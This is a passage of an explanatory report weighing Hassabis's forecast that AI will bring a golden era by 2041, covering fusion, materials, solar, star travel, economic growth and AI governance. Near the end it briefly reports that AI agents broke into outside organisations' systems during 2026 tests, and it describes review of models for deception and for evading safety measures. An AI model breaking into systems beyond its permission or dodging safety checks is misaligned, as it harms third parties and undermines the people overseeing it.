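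The plant also has to run reliably for years and pay back its cost. In July 2026 researchers proposed a measure called "economic Q", which accounts for construction costs and the price of energy (nuclear-news, *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?*, 2026). In a survey of 56 fusion companies, the main long-term challenges were materials that can withstand neutrons, power efficiency and enough tritium (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). Neutrons from the reaction gradually damage the chamber. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so each plant will have to make its own from lithium. SPARC could reach its target gain without solving either the neutron damage or the tritium supply.

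### What AI does for fusion

AI's best-established use in fusion is controlling the plasma. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network to adjust the magnets of the TCV research tokamak. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator before the researchers ran it on the real machine. DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* describes a "snowflake" plasma that could spread exhaust heat over more of the wall, and two separate plasmas held at once, which TCV had never done before. The researchers only had to change the goal for each shape. TCV is a small machine that doesn't burn tritium, so controlling a power plant will be harder.

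Google DeepMind has worked with CFS for several years, and the two companies formed a research partnership in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three joint projects:

- **Simulation.** A program called TORAX calculates how heat, current and matter move through the plasma. CFS can use it to run millions of virtual experiments before switching SPARC on.
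- **Choosing settings.** AI agents search for combinations of magnet currents, fuel and heating that produce the most power within the machine's limits. One of the search tools is AlphaEvolve.
- **Managing heat.** SPARC will release intense heat onto a small area of wall. AI is learning to sweep it back and forth with the magnets so that no spot gets too hot.

Choosing settings by hand is slow. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) explains that a designer proposes a sequence of settings, retunes the controller and runs a simulation. Small changes often cause the plasma to be lost or a magnet's limits to be exceeded, and someone then has to work out why. A learned controller can control the simulated plasma through the whole start-up, including the moment when the plasma pulls away from the wall, which usually requires switching to a different control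 method.

These tools could help CFS get good results from SPARC sooner. CFS manager Devon Battaglia said TORAX had saved the team "countless hours" in setting up simulations. But most of the benefit comes once engineers have built the machine, and the simulations will need correcting when SPARC produces its first data. Google has money at stake, because it has invested in CFS and agreed to buy power from it.

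### Gemini 4 and the shape of the magnetic field

AI has also contributed to the theory of stellarators, which hold the plasma in a twisted ring. They can run continuously more easily than tokamaks, but their complicated shape makes them hard to design. The designer needs a magnetic field B whose force balances the plasma's pressure p everywhere, which means solving (∇ × B) × B = ∇p. The surfaces of equal pressure should also fit inside one another, so that heat escapes slowly.

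The mathematician Harold Grad argued in the 1960s that, apart from a few symmetrical shapes, no families of smooth solutions like this exist. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) disproved this in September in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*. They set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed plan for the proof. GPT and Claude models then filled in technical details, helped with calculations and wrote a version of the proof in Lean. Landreman's *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (2026), also published in September, gives counterexamples with explicit formulas.

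In October, a Google DeepMind paper, *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026), extended Landreman's two families of solutions to less symmetrical shapes. For one family, it starts with a known tokamak solution, adds a term that makes the top half differ from the bottom, and stretches the result sideways. If the new term is zero, the result is Landreman's solution.

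The TechRadar article *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented this as Gemini 4 Argon helping to "shatter" a 59-year-old theory within hours. But mathematicians had already refuted the conjecture, with help from rival companies' models. A follow-up paper in November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026), found solutions whose shape repeats three or more times around the ring. Its acknowledgements credit Gemini 4 agents with assistance, while people posed the problem, guided the agents and checked the results.

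The practical benefit is better testing of the programs that simulate stellarators. These programs usually assume a symmetry that halves the number of unknowns, and programmers need exact solutions without that symmetry to check the programs' answers when it is absent. Engineers were already designing and running stellarators with approximate solutions, so the new results don't remove an obstacle to building a power plant.

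### How much electricity fusion could supply by 2041

SPARC should start up soon. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that it would be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. In August 2026, CFS chief executive Bob Mumgaard said it was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Four days later, Shankland wrote that it would begin operating "in coming months". CFS will begin with low-power runs and work up to a Q above 1.

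Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers in June on the physics of ARC, its first power plant, which should generate about 400 megawatts of electricity in Virginia from the early 2030s. A plant with a sound design can still be late or too expensive. In the industry survey, 71% of companies expected a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s". Fusion companies depend on investors who want early dates, and the field has a record of delays. The international ITER project in France originally planned its first plasma for 2016, but its 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034 and full operation with tritium in 2039.

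Even if ARC opens on time, fusion will supply very little of the world's energy by 2041. MIT researchers modelled fusion's growth for the International Atomic Energy Agency and projected 2 terawatt-hours in 2035 and 375 in 2050, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid by the 2030s* (2025). The 2035 figure is less than the 3.2 or so terawatt-hours that one ARC plant would produce in a year if it ran 90% of the time. The projection gives no figure for 2041, but the table shows two ways to estimate one, along with two simple scenarios based on ARC.

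| Assumption | Output in 2041 (terawatt-hours) | Share of world electricity generated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT projection, growing by the same percentage each year from 2035 to 2050 | 16 | 0.05% |
| MIT projection, growing by the same amount each year from 2035 to 2050 | 151 | 0.5% |
| One ARC in 2032, then the number of plants doubles every two years | 71 | 0.2% |
| One ARC in 2032, then the number of plants doubles every year | 1,600 | 5% |

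The last row requires 512 plants by 2041, half of them finished in the final year. Solar power has recently taken about three years to double, and factories can make solar panels by the million. Electricity also accounts for only 23% of the energy that people and businesses use. Das reports in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* that the International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks the share could reach about 35% by 2035. At today's share, even 512 plants would meet about 1% of total energy demand.

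Fusion could matter much more after that. MIT projects that it will generate nearly 25,000 terawatt-hours in 2100, or about 80% of the electricity the world generated in 2024. In MIT's cheapest scenario, with plants costing $2,800 per kilowatt in 2050, fusion supplies up to half of all electricity by 2100, according to Green Building Africa. At that price, an ARC-sized plant would cost about $1.1 billion. Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA INTERNACIONAL DE ENERGIA ATÔMICA VÊ AVANÇOS NA FUSÃO NUCLEAR* puts the investment needed at $80 billion, while private fusion companies have raised about $14 billion so far.

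AI might beat these projections by finding a much cheaper design. Even if AGI arrived in 2029 and produced one within two years, engineers would still have to build a prototype, test how its walls withstand neutrons, and then build hundreds of plants before 2041. The wall tests are particularly hard to rush because the damage accumulates over years of operation.

### Solar power and batteries

Solar power has become cheap with little help from AI. The average cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The main causes were larger factories, better cells, government support and strong competition between Chinese manufacturers. For decades, the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number made doubled.

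The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack has also fallen, by more than 90% since 2010, and BloombergNEF's survey put it at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Packs for storing grid electricity were cheaper, at about $70. At these prices, solar farms in sunny places can afford to store some of their output for the evening.

Annual solar generation rose by about 470 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than MIT expects all the world's fusion plants to produce in 2050. If Hassabis's prediction about energy comes true by 2041, solar power and batteries will probably be the main reason.

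AI could still improve both. Panels that combine silicon with perovskite, a crystal that absorbs different colours of light, convert more sunlight than silicon can alone, but perovskite degrades faster. AI could search for more durable versions. The savings from better panels would be limited because land, frames, wiring and labour also cost money. If panels make up a third of the cost of a solar farm, even free panels would cut that cost by only a third. More efficient panels save somewhat more, since the same output needs less land and fewer frames.

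The grid is often the slowest part of the build-out. In 2023 the IEA estimated that new power lines usually take 5 to 15 years to plan, approve and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for a new renewable energy project. AI can help engineers plan routes and fit more power onto existing lines, but it can't settle disputes with landowners. A line proposed in 2031 could easily be finished too late for Hassabis's 10-to-15-year window.

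AI is also increasing demand for energy. It could help increase supply too, as Mumgaard told Axios, but the extra demand is coming first. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres' electricity use to rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. That increase is larger than MIT's entire projection for fusion 20 years later.

### New materials

Progress in solar cells, batteries and fusion chambers depends on better materials. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were stable enough to be promising. Researchers had previously identified about 48,000 stable crystals.

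GNoME generates candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or by trying new combinations. A neural network predicts each candidate's energy, and a slower calculation based on quantum physics checks the best ones. The results become training data for the next round. A crystal counts as stable if no other arrangement of the same elements, including a mixture of several materials, would have lower energy. Finding stable crystals meets Hassabis's three criteria for problems suited to AI, with the quantum calculation as the simulator.

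Google DeepMind noted that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals. But in 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds. More than 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements, so they are useless for most purposes. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that scientists had made hundreds of the materials, which supports the predictions of stability but doesn't answer the objection about usefulness.

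On the day GNoME came out, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley reported the first results from A-Lab, whose robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. The team chose 58 target materials using computed predictions, including some from Google DeepMind, and said that A-Lab had made 41 of them in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues checked the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

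Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues objected mainly that the computer predicts crystals in which every kind of atom has its own place, whereas in a hot furnace similar atoms often swap places at random. This disorder can produce a compound that chemists already know, which they thought had happened in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. Ceder replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-rays more carefully. A later correction settled the count at 36 of 57, but did not resolve the disagreement over which compounds were new.

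The same dispute arose again in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals with requested properties, produced one with a target stiffness under compression of 200 gigapascals. Chemists made it and measured 169, which is close for a first attempt. Mikkel Juelsholt, another chemist, then argued that the sample was a disordered compound reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

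A group led from MIT had a clearer success that year. It generated more than 10 million candidates with unusual atomic patterns, simulated 26,000 in detail and made two new compounds, whose magnetic properties broadly matched the predictions. The compounds were for research on quantum materials, so they have no direct use in energy. The work also shows how few candidates reach a laboratory. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026 to speed up this step.

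Evidence that AI speeds up materials research in companies is weaker than it once looked. A widely discussed 2024 paper reported that scientists in a corporate laboratory discovered 44% more materials after they began using AI. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data, which came from one of its doctoral students.

A new material also takes years to become a product. Chemists identified the key material of the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1980, and Sony began selling the battery in 1991. Researchers made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, and the first commercial panels to combine perovskite with silicon shipped in 2024. A material discovered in 2026 that took 15 years to reach the market would arrive in 2041, too late to change the energy supply within the period Hassabis predicted. AI could shorten the process by predicting which materials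 are easy to manufacture. But batteries and panels have to last for a decade or more, and accelerated ageing tests can only partly replace years of actual use.

### Travel to the stars

Hassabis's 2025 remark that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030 attracted criticism. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins (2025) grouped it with other confident claims and arbitrary timetables from AI executives. Wilkins wrote that most experts considered even AGI within a year "wildly far-fetched". Burleigh records that Hassabis had made the prediction conditional by starting with "If that all happens". Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did then, but the physical obstacles to star travel have not changed.

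The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light-years away, or 40 trillion kilometres. The spacecraft Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, and at that speed the journey would take about 75,000 years. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years, so if it set out in 2041, it would arrive in 2083.

Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to that speed would take more than eight months of the world's energy supply. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so a ship with a mass of 10⁶ kilograms would have 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules at 3 × 10⁷ metres a second. The world uses about 6.5 × 10²⁰ joules a year.

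That is the minimum, because a rocket also has to accelerate its own fuel. Suppose a fusion engine expels exhaust at 10,000 kilometres a second, about the speed British engineers assumed in the 1970s for Project Daedalus, their design for an uncrewed starship. By the rocket equation, the starting mass divided by the final mass is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. Reaching 30,000 kilometres a second gives a ratio of e³, or about 20. Stopping at the destination doubles Δv, which raises the ratio to e⁶, or about 400. The 1,000-tonne ship would have to leave with about 400,000 tonnes of fuel, and its exhaust would carry as much energy as the world uses in 31 years.

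The fuel would supply this energy, so the ship wouldn't draw on the world's power stations. But someone would have to produce the fuel and assemble it in space. Daedalus would have needed 50,000 tonnes, including a form of helium so rare on Earth that its designers planned to collect it from Jupiter. The ship would also need protection from dust, since hitting a one-gram grain at a tenth of light speed would release about as much energy as 100 tonnes of TNT.

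A superintelligent AI might design a better engine or a lighter ship. It could also design a sail pushed by lasers, which wouldn't need to carry fuel, or send machines instead of people. A one-gram probe at a fifth of light speed has a kinetic energy of only 500,000 kilowatt-hours, though the lasers would use far more. Launching such a probe by 2041 is conceivable, but it wouldn't take people to the stars. A crewed ship would need fusion engines, industry in space and life-support systems that work for decades, none of which exists.

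AI's present uses in spaceflight are much more modest. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars steers itself around rocks because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. In December 2025, the rover drove about 450 metres over two days along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned from orbital images. Engineers first tested the commands on a simulated rover.

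## From discoveries to radical abundance

Radical abundance is the only one of Hassabis's predictions that covers the whole economy, and discoveries alone would not bring it about. A new battery or a working fusion plant makes people richer only after companies build factories, train staff and reorganise their work around it. This took decades with electricity. Early factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign. By Rinehart's account, manufacturers did not experiment freely with new methods until after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first public power stations opened.

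### Where the phrase comes from

The American engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, made the phrase "radical abundance" known with his 2013 book of that name. The book describes machines that would build products from common raw materials by guiding molecules into place. Computers had made copying text and music almost free, and Drexler expected these machines to do something similar for physical goods. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued in the early 2000s that such machines could not work as Drexler described, and nobody has built a general-purpose one.

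Hassabis's argument starts with AI finding a clean and almost free source of energy, which would then make other things cheap. In his 2025 interview with Wired, he gave the example of water. Removing salt from seawater takes a lot of energy, so free energy would end water shortages and the conflicts they cause.

Rough figures suggest that free energy would help less than this implies. Suppose a desalination plant spends 60 cents to produce a cubic metre of water, using 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy accounts for 21 cents, so free energy would cut the cost by about a third. The other 39 cents pays for membranes, pumps, buildings and staff. Hassabis could reply that AI will make those cheaper too, but then abundance depends on progress in many areas at once.

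### Why the scarcest input limits output

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a model of growth around this problem. They treat the economy as a set of essential tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. They call the tasks "weak links" because, as with a chain, the weakest one limits the whole.

As in Erdil's argument about AI research, the strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti assume is well below 1. If σ is 0.5 and there are two equally important tasks, total output is 2/(1/M + 1/H), where machines produce M in one task and people produce H in the other. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the tasks were good substitutes.

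| Machines' task (M) | People's task (H) | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in what machines produce only doubles total output, the same ceiling that Amdahl's law sets for a project that is half experiments. People could move from the first task to the second, and if that doubled H, total output would reach about 4. Output would grow far more if machines took over the second task as well.

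The same reasoning applies to a single product such as software, which makes up about 2% of US output. In this model, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer if nothing else changed. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because people would use some of the extra software to invent things.

Jones and Tonetti tested the model against US history. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so growth has come mainly from handing more tasks to machines. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in private businesses' total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate when machines took over each task, and they call this step "heroic".

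They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model predicts extremely fast growth by then. The paper is preliminary, and its results have changed a good deal between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

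### When machines can do all the work

An economy can't build more people the way it builds more machines. A second excavator adds little without a second driver. Models of explosive growth remove this limit by assuming that AI and robots can do all the work, so every new robot is also a new worker.

Suppose a fully automated economy produces enough, after replacing worn-out equipment and supplying consumers, to grow by 50% a year. After 15 years it would be 438 times as large. If some of the machines also do research, each generation is cheaper or better than the last, so the growth rate rises. Jones and Tonetti list seven works that raise this possibility, including one that Erdil co-wrote in 2023. A common threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year.

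Both sides can use the same equations, but they disagree about when, or whether, machines will be able to do every essential task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers can calculate very fast, for example, but people still decide which calculations to do. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier. Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30%.

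AI's record so far partly supports each side. People still chose the problems behind AI's major mathematical results of 2026, as Jones would expect, but AI took over much of the inventive work sooner than most people had predicted. Physical work is a bigger obstacle to explosive growth before 2041. Even if AI could control a robot as well as a person controls their hands, companies would still have to build billions of robots, along with the mines, chip factories and power lines to supply them. An automated economy could grow by 50% a year only if it could build all of that in about two years.

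### What growth rate abundance implies

Small differences in annual growth add up to very large ones over the 15 years to 2041.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times | Income per person in the US over the long run |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | Faster than any rich country grows now, except briefly |
| 10% | 7 years | 4.2 times | China between about 1980 and 2010 |
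| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | The usual threshold for explosive growth |

Even growth of 10% a year would leave the world well short of ending scarcity. World output per person is about $24,000 a year, adjusted for price differences between countries. Fifteen years of such growth would multiply that by 4.2, to around $100,000. That is somewhat more than the US level today, and Americans still can't afford everything they want.

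In his July essay, Hassabis again compared AGI to "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He gave no growth rate, but one possible reference point is Britain, where income per person roughly doubled in the century after 1760.

- If AGI brought the same doubling in a decade, income would grow by about 7% a year.
- If the increase were also ten times as large, income would rise 11-fold in a decade, or by 27% a year.
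- The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* has a more extreme reading in its headline. Ten revolutions in one decade would mean ten doublings, which is 100% growth a year and a thousandfold increase.

The second reading, 27% a year, fits Hassabis's words best. No large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade, and doing so would require growth close to what the explosive models describe. But he may have meant AI's effect on people's lives rather than on output. A cheap pill that cured Alzheimer's disease would greatly benefit patients but might reduce measured output, because families would spend less on care.

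### What AI has done to the economy so far

So far AI has made the US economy slightly larger, mainly through extra spending by companies building data centres and by people whose shares have risen in value. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. He found that data centres had raised output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but imported equipment accounted for most of that. The effect was about 0.6% including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. He describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large" and left them out of the calculation.

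This spending has also made some things scarcer. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that demand from AI companies had pushed up the price of memory chips and that buyers of consumer electronics were paying more as a result. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Fed economists, found that the price effects were large enough to raise headline inflation. New chip factories should eventually ease the shortage, but so far AI has raised demand more than supply.

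Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the argument that it has, based on US productivity growth roughly doubling in 2025. On this view, companies are coming out of a "J-curve", in which productivity first falls while they reorganise and then rises. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI, although they expect large effects later. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who is more sceptical, told Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) that productivity growth had slowed again in 2026 and that total factor productivity was falling.

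Software shows how a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. With σ at 0.5, the weak-link formula gives the same 30% rise in releases from a 180% rise in coding if coding is about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else gets faster. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code.

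The gap may narrow as companies adapt. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. That suggests quality held up, though a proposed change is not yet a finished product.

*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers another explanation for the small effects so far. All three authors work on AGI at or with Google DeepMind. In a note on the essay, Imas argues that benchmarks test single agents, while companies depend on many workers coordinating. The economy may therefore change little until AI agents can cooperate well, and then change quickly. If so, today's weak productivity figures are a poor basis for forecasting the 2030s.

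Economists' forecasts mostly remain far below what radical abundance would need.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth for a decade |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024 | AI adds 0.7 percentage points a year over the same period |
| Furman, July 2026 | Growth in output per hour rises from 1.5% to about 2.5% |
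| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Economic growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones, fastest scenario | Economic growth reaches 13% by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Economic growth reaches at least 30% by 2040 |

The growth Furman forecasts would be a considerable achievement by past standards. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) notes that US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that. But an extra percentage point of annual growth would make output per hour only 16% higher after 15 years than it would otherwise be. The two forecasts from 2024 are the least useful now because AI could do much less then.

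Investors seem to expect more. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Wachter and Wachter estimate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the investment planned through 2027 makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector 2.7-fold. The estimate covers only that sector and reflects what companies are betting on, which may not happen.

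### Who would share in the abundance

An economy could grow very fast and still leave most people with little to spend. Some goods would stay scarce in any case. If land made up half the price of a home, robots that built houses for free would cut that price by half at most. People with more money to spend might also bid up the price of land in popular places.

Wages are a larger problem. As long as a few essential tasks still require people, those who do them can earn a great deal. Once machines can do everything, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs. Full automation, the assumption that makes growth explosive, would therefore also remove the income that most people live on. If output rose 4.2-fold but the share going to wages fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would fall by 30%.

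Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only small and mixed effects on jobs so far, mainly among people early in their careers. Imas expects the impact to appear in wages before employment, so it may be late to show up in job figures.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement on these risks, *We Must Act Now*, in July 2026. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts 16 Nobel laureates among them, while *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) counts 15. The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within 10 years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Hassabis makes a similar comparison, but the statement gives large-scale job losses as much prominence as higher living standards. Acemoglu signed it despite his low forecast for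 productivity. One of its organisers, Anton Korinek, said that economists were "driving in the fog", and the statement contains no detailed policies.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have been more specific. Hassabis is one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI that do not represent Google's official view. One essay, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), evaluates eleven policies on whether they would protect people's welfare, give them a say, work in a range of possible futures and be practical to introduce.

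A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures and recommends starting from a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low earnings. It might pay $20,000 a year to someone with no earnings and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned, so that payments stop once earnings reach $40,000. The payments would rise automatically if wages fell, so governments would not need to know in advance how many jobs AI will eliminate. The researchers used automated agents to assess the options, which is a reason for caution about the ranking.

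AI companies have an interest in proposing remedies that let them keep building AI, but their proposals can also cost them money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends better unemployment insurance if job losses are moderate. It considers basic income, public wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, though Anthropic says it is less sure of the answers in that case.

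These remedies differ in who ends up controlling the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare three main options:

- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. People can spend it as they like, but they depend on the government to keep paying.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The government owns shares and pays out the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives the dividends if a company moves abroad.
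- **Universal basic capital.** Each person owns shares directly and can vote on how companies use them.

The argument for giving people capital as well as cash is political. Workers won votes and welfare states partly because employers and governments needed their labour, and they could strike. If nobody needed their labour, people would lose that power, and a future government might stop supporting them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support elderly and disabled people on a large scale. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, while the owners of a fully automated economy might never expect to need support.

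Some people conclude that abundance depends more on politics than on technology. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* argues that if AGI concentrates wealth, it will be because of the institutions people chose, and that changes to taxation, company ownership and public services could prevent it. Food is the best evidence for this view. The world already grows enough for everyone, yet the United Nations estimates that about 670 million people went hungry in 2024.

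Growth would still make sharing much easier. If output per person rose 4.2-fold, a government could pay everyone today's average income with 24% of output. Rich countries already collect about a third of their output in tax. Much of that comes from wages, however, so they would have to find ways to tax the owners of the machines instead. Hassabis acknowledges in his essay that a "post-scarcity world" would need new economic models, and says technologists should not settle such questions alone.

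## What "done right" requires

Hassabis's whole forecast is conditional on AI being "done right", so it depends on a second prediction, that people will manage AI well. If there were a 70% chance of managing AI well, and a 60% chance that this would bring a golden era by 2041, the forecast would have a 42% chance of coming true, assuming that no golden era can come any other way. Hassabis gave Fortune neither probability. In May he warned that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). By his own account, the world was not meeting his "done right" condition in mid-2026. He wrote in his July essay that people could solve the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time, but that "we aren't doing that" at present.

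### Misuse and loss of control

Hassabis worries that people will use AI to do harm. Advanced models have already caused cybersecurity problems, and he thinks nuclear and biological threats may follow. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he called the cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, such abilities could be in open-source models, which no government can recall once people have downloaded them.

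A disaster of this kind could stop a golden era even if most people survived it. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last one in 2023. An epidemic engineered with AI could turn governments against AI in biology in the same way. Precautions could hold back research too. A model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a virus, so developers may have to withhold abilities that medical researchers want.

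He also worries that people will lose control of AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. If people lost control of much more capable systems, discoveries might continue or even speed up, but they might no longer benefit anyone. People might also never regain control, whereas research could recover from most misuse.

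### A standards body for advanced models

Hassabis's July proposal is his fullest account of what "done right" would involve. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

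The new body would work as follows:

1. It sets benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and raises them as AI improves.
2. Companies voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety measures.
3. The body updates its tests about every three months and eventually writes its own, which it keeps secret so that companies can't train their models to pass them.
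4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before a company can deploy it in the US.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The US government was already intervening without a set procedure. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A public body would at least let companies and outsiders know the standard.

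Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning their own body, to start by early 2027. They also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that two months later there were still no new laws and other company leaders had made further proposals.

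| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Tests before release, compulsory later; a coordinated slowdown if necessary |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, September | Their own body, without government oversight | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; no enforcement powers announced |
| Amodei, November | The US government | Audits, a 60- to 90-day wait before a model may help build the next one, and power to block training or release |
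| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, November | The companies, by agreement | Limits on how far AI may surpass people, which rise only when companies prove their safeguards |
| Supporters of a ban | Governments | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe |

The pre-release review in Hassabis's plan does not cover a model that a company is already using internally, perhaps to build the next one. Amodei's plan is meant to fill this gap. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, which an outside reviewer might not have seen. In Hassabis's plan, only the coordinated slowdown would affect this stage, and he does not say what would trigger it.

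### Is wrong regulation worse than none?

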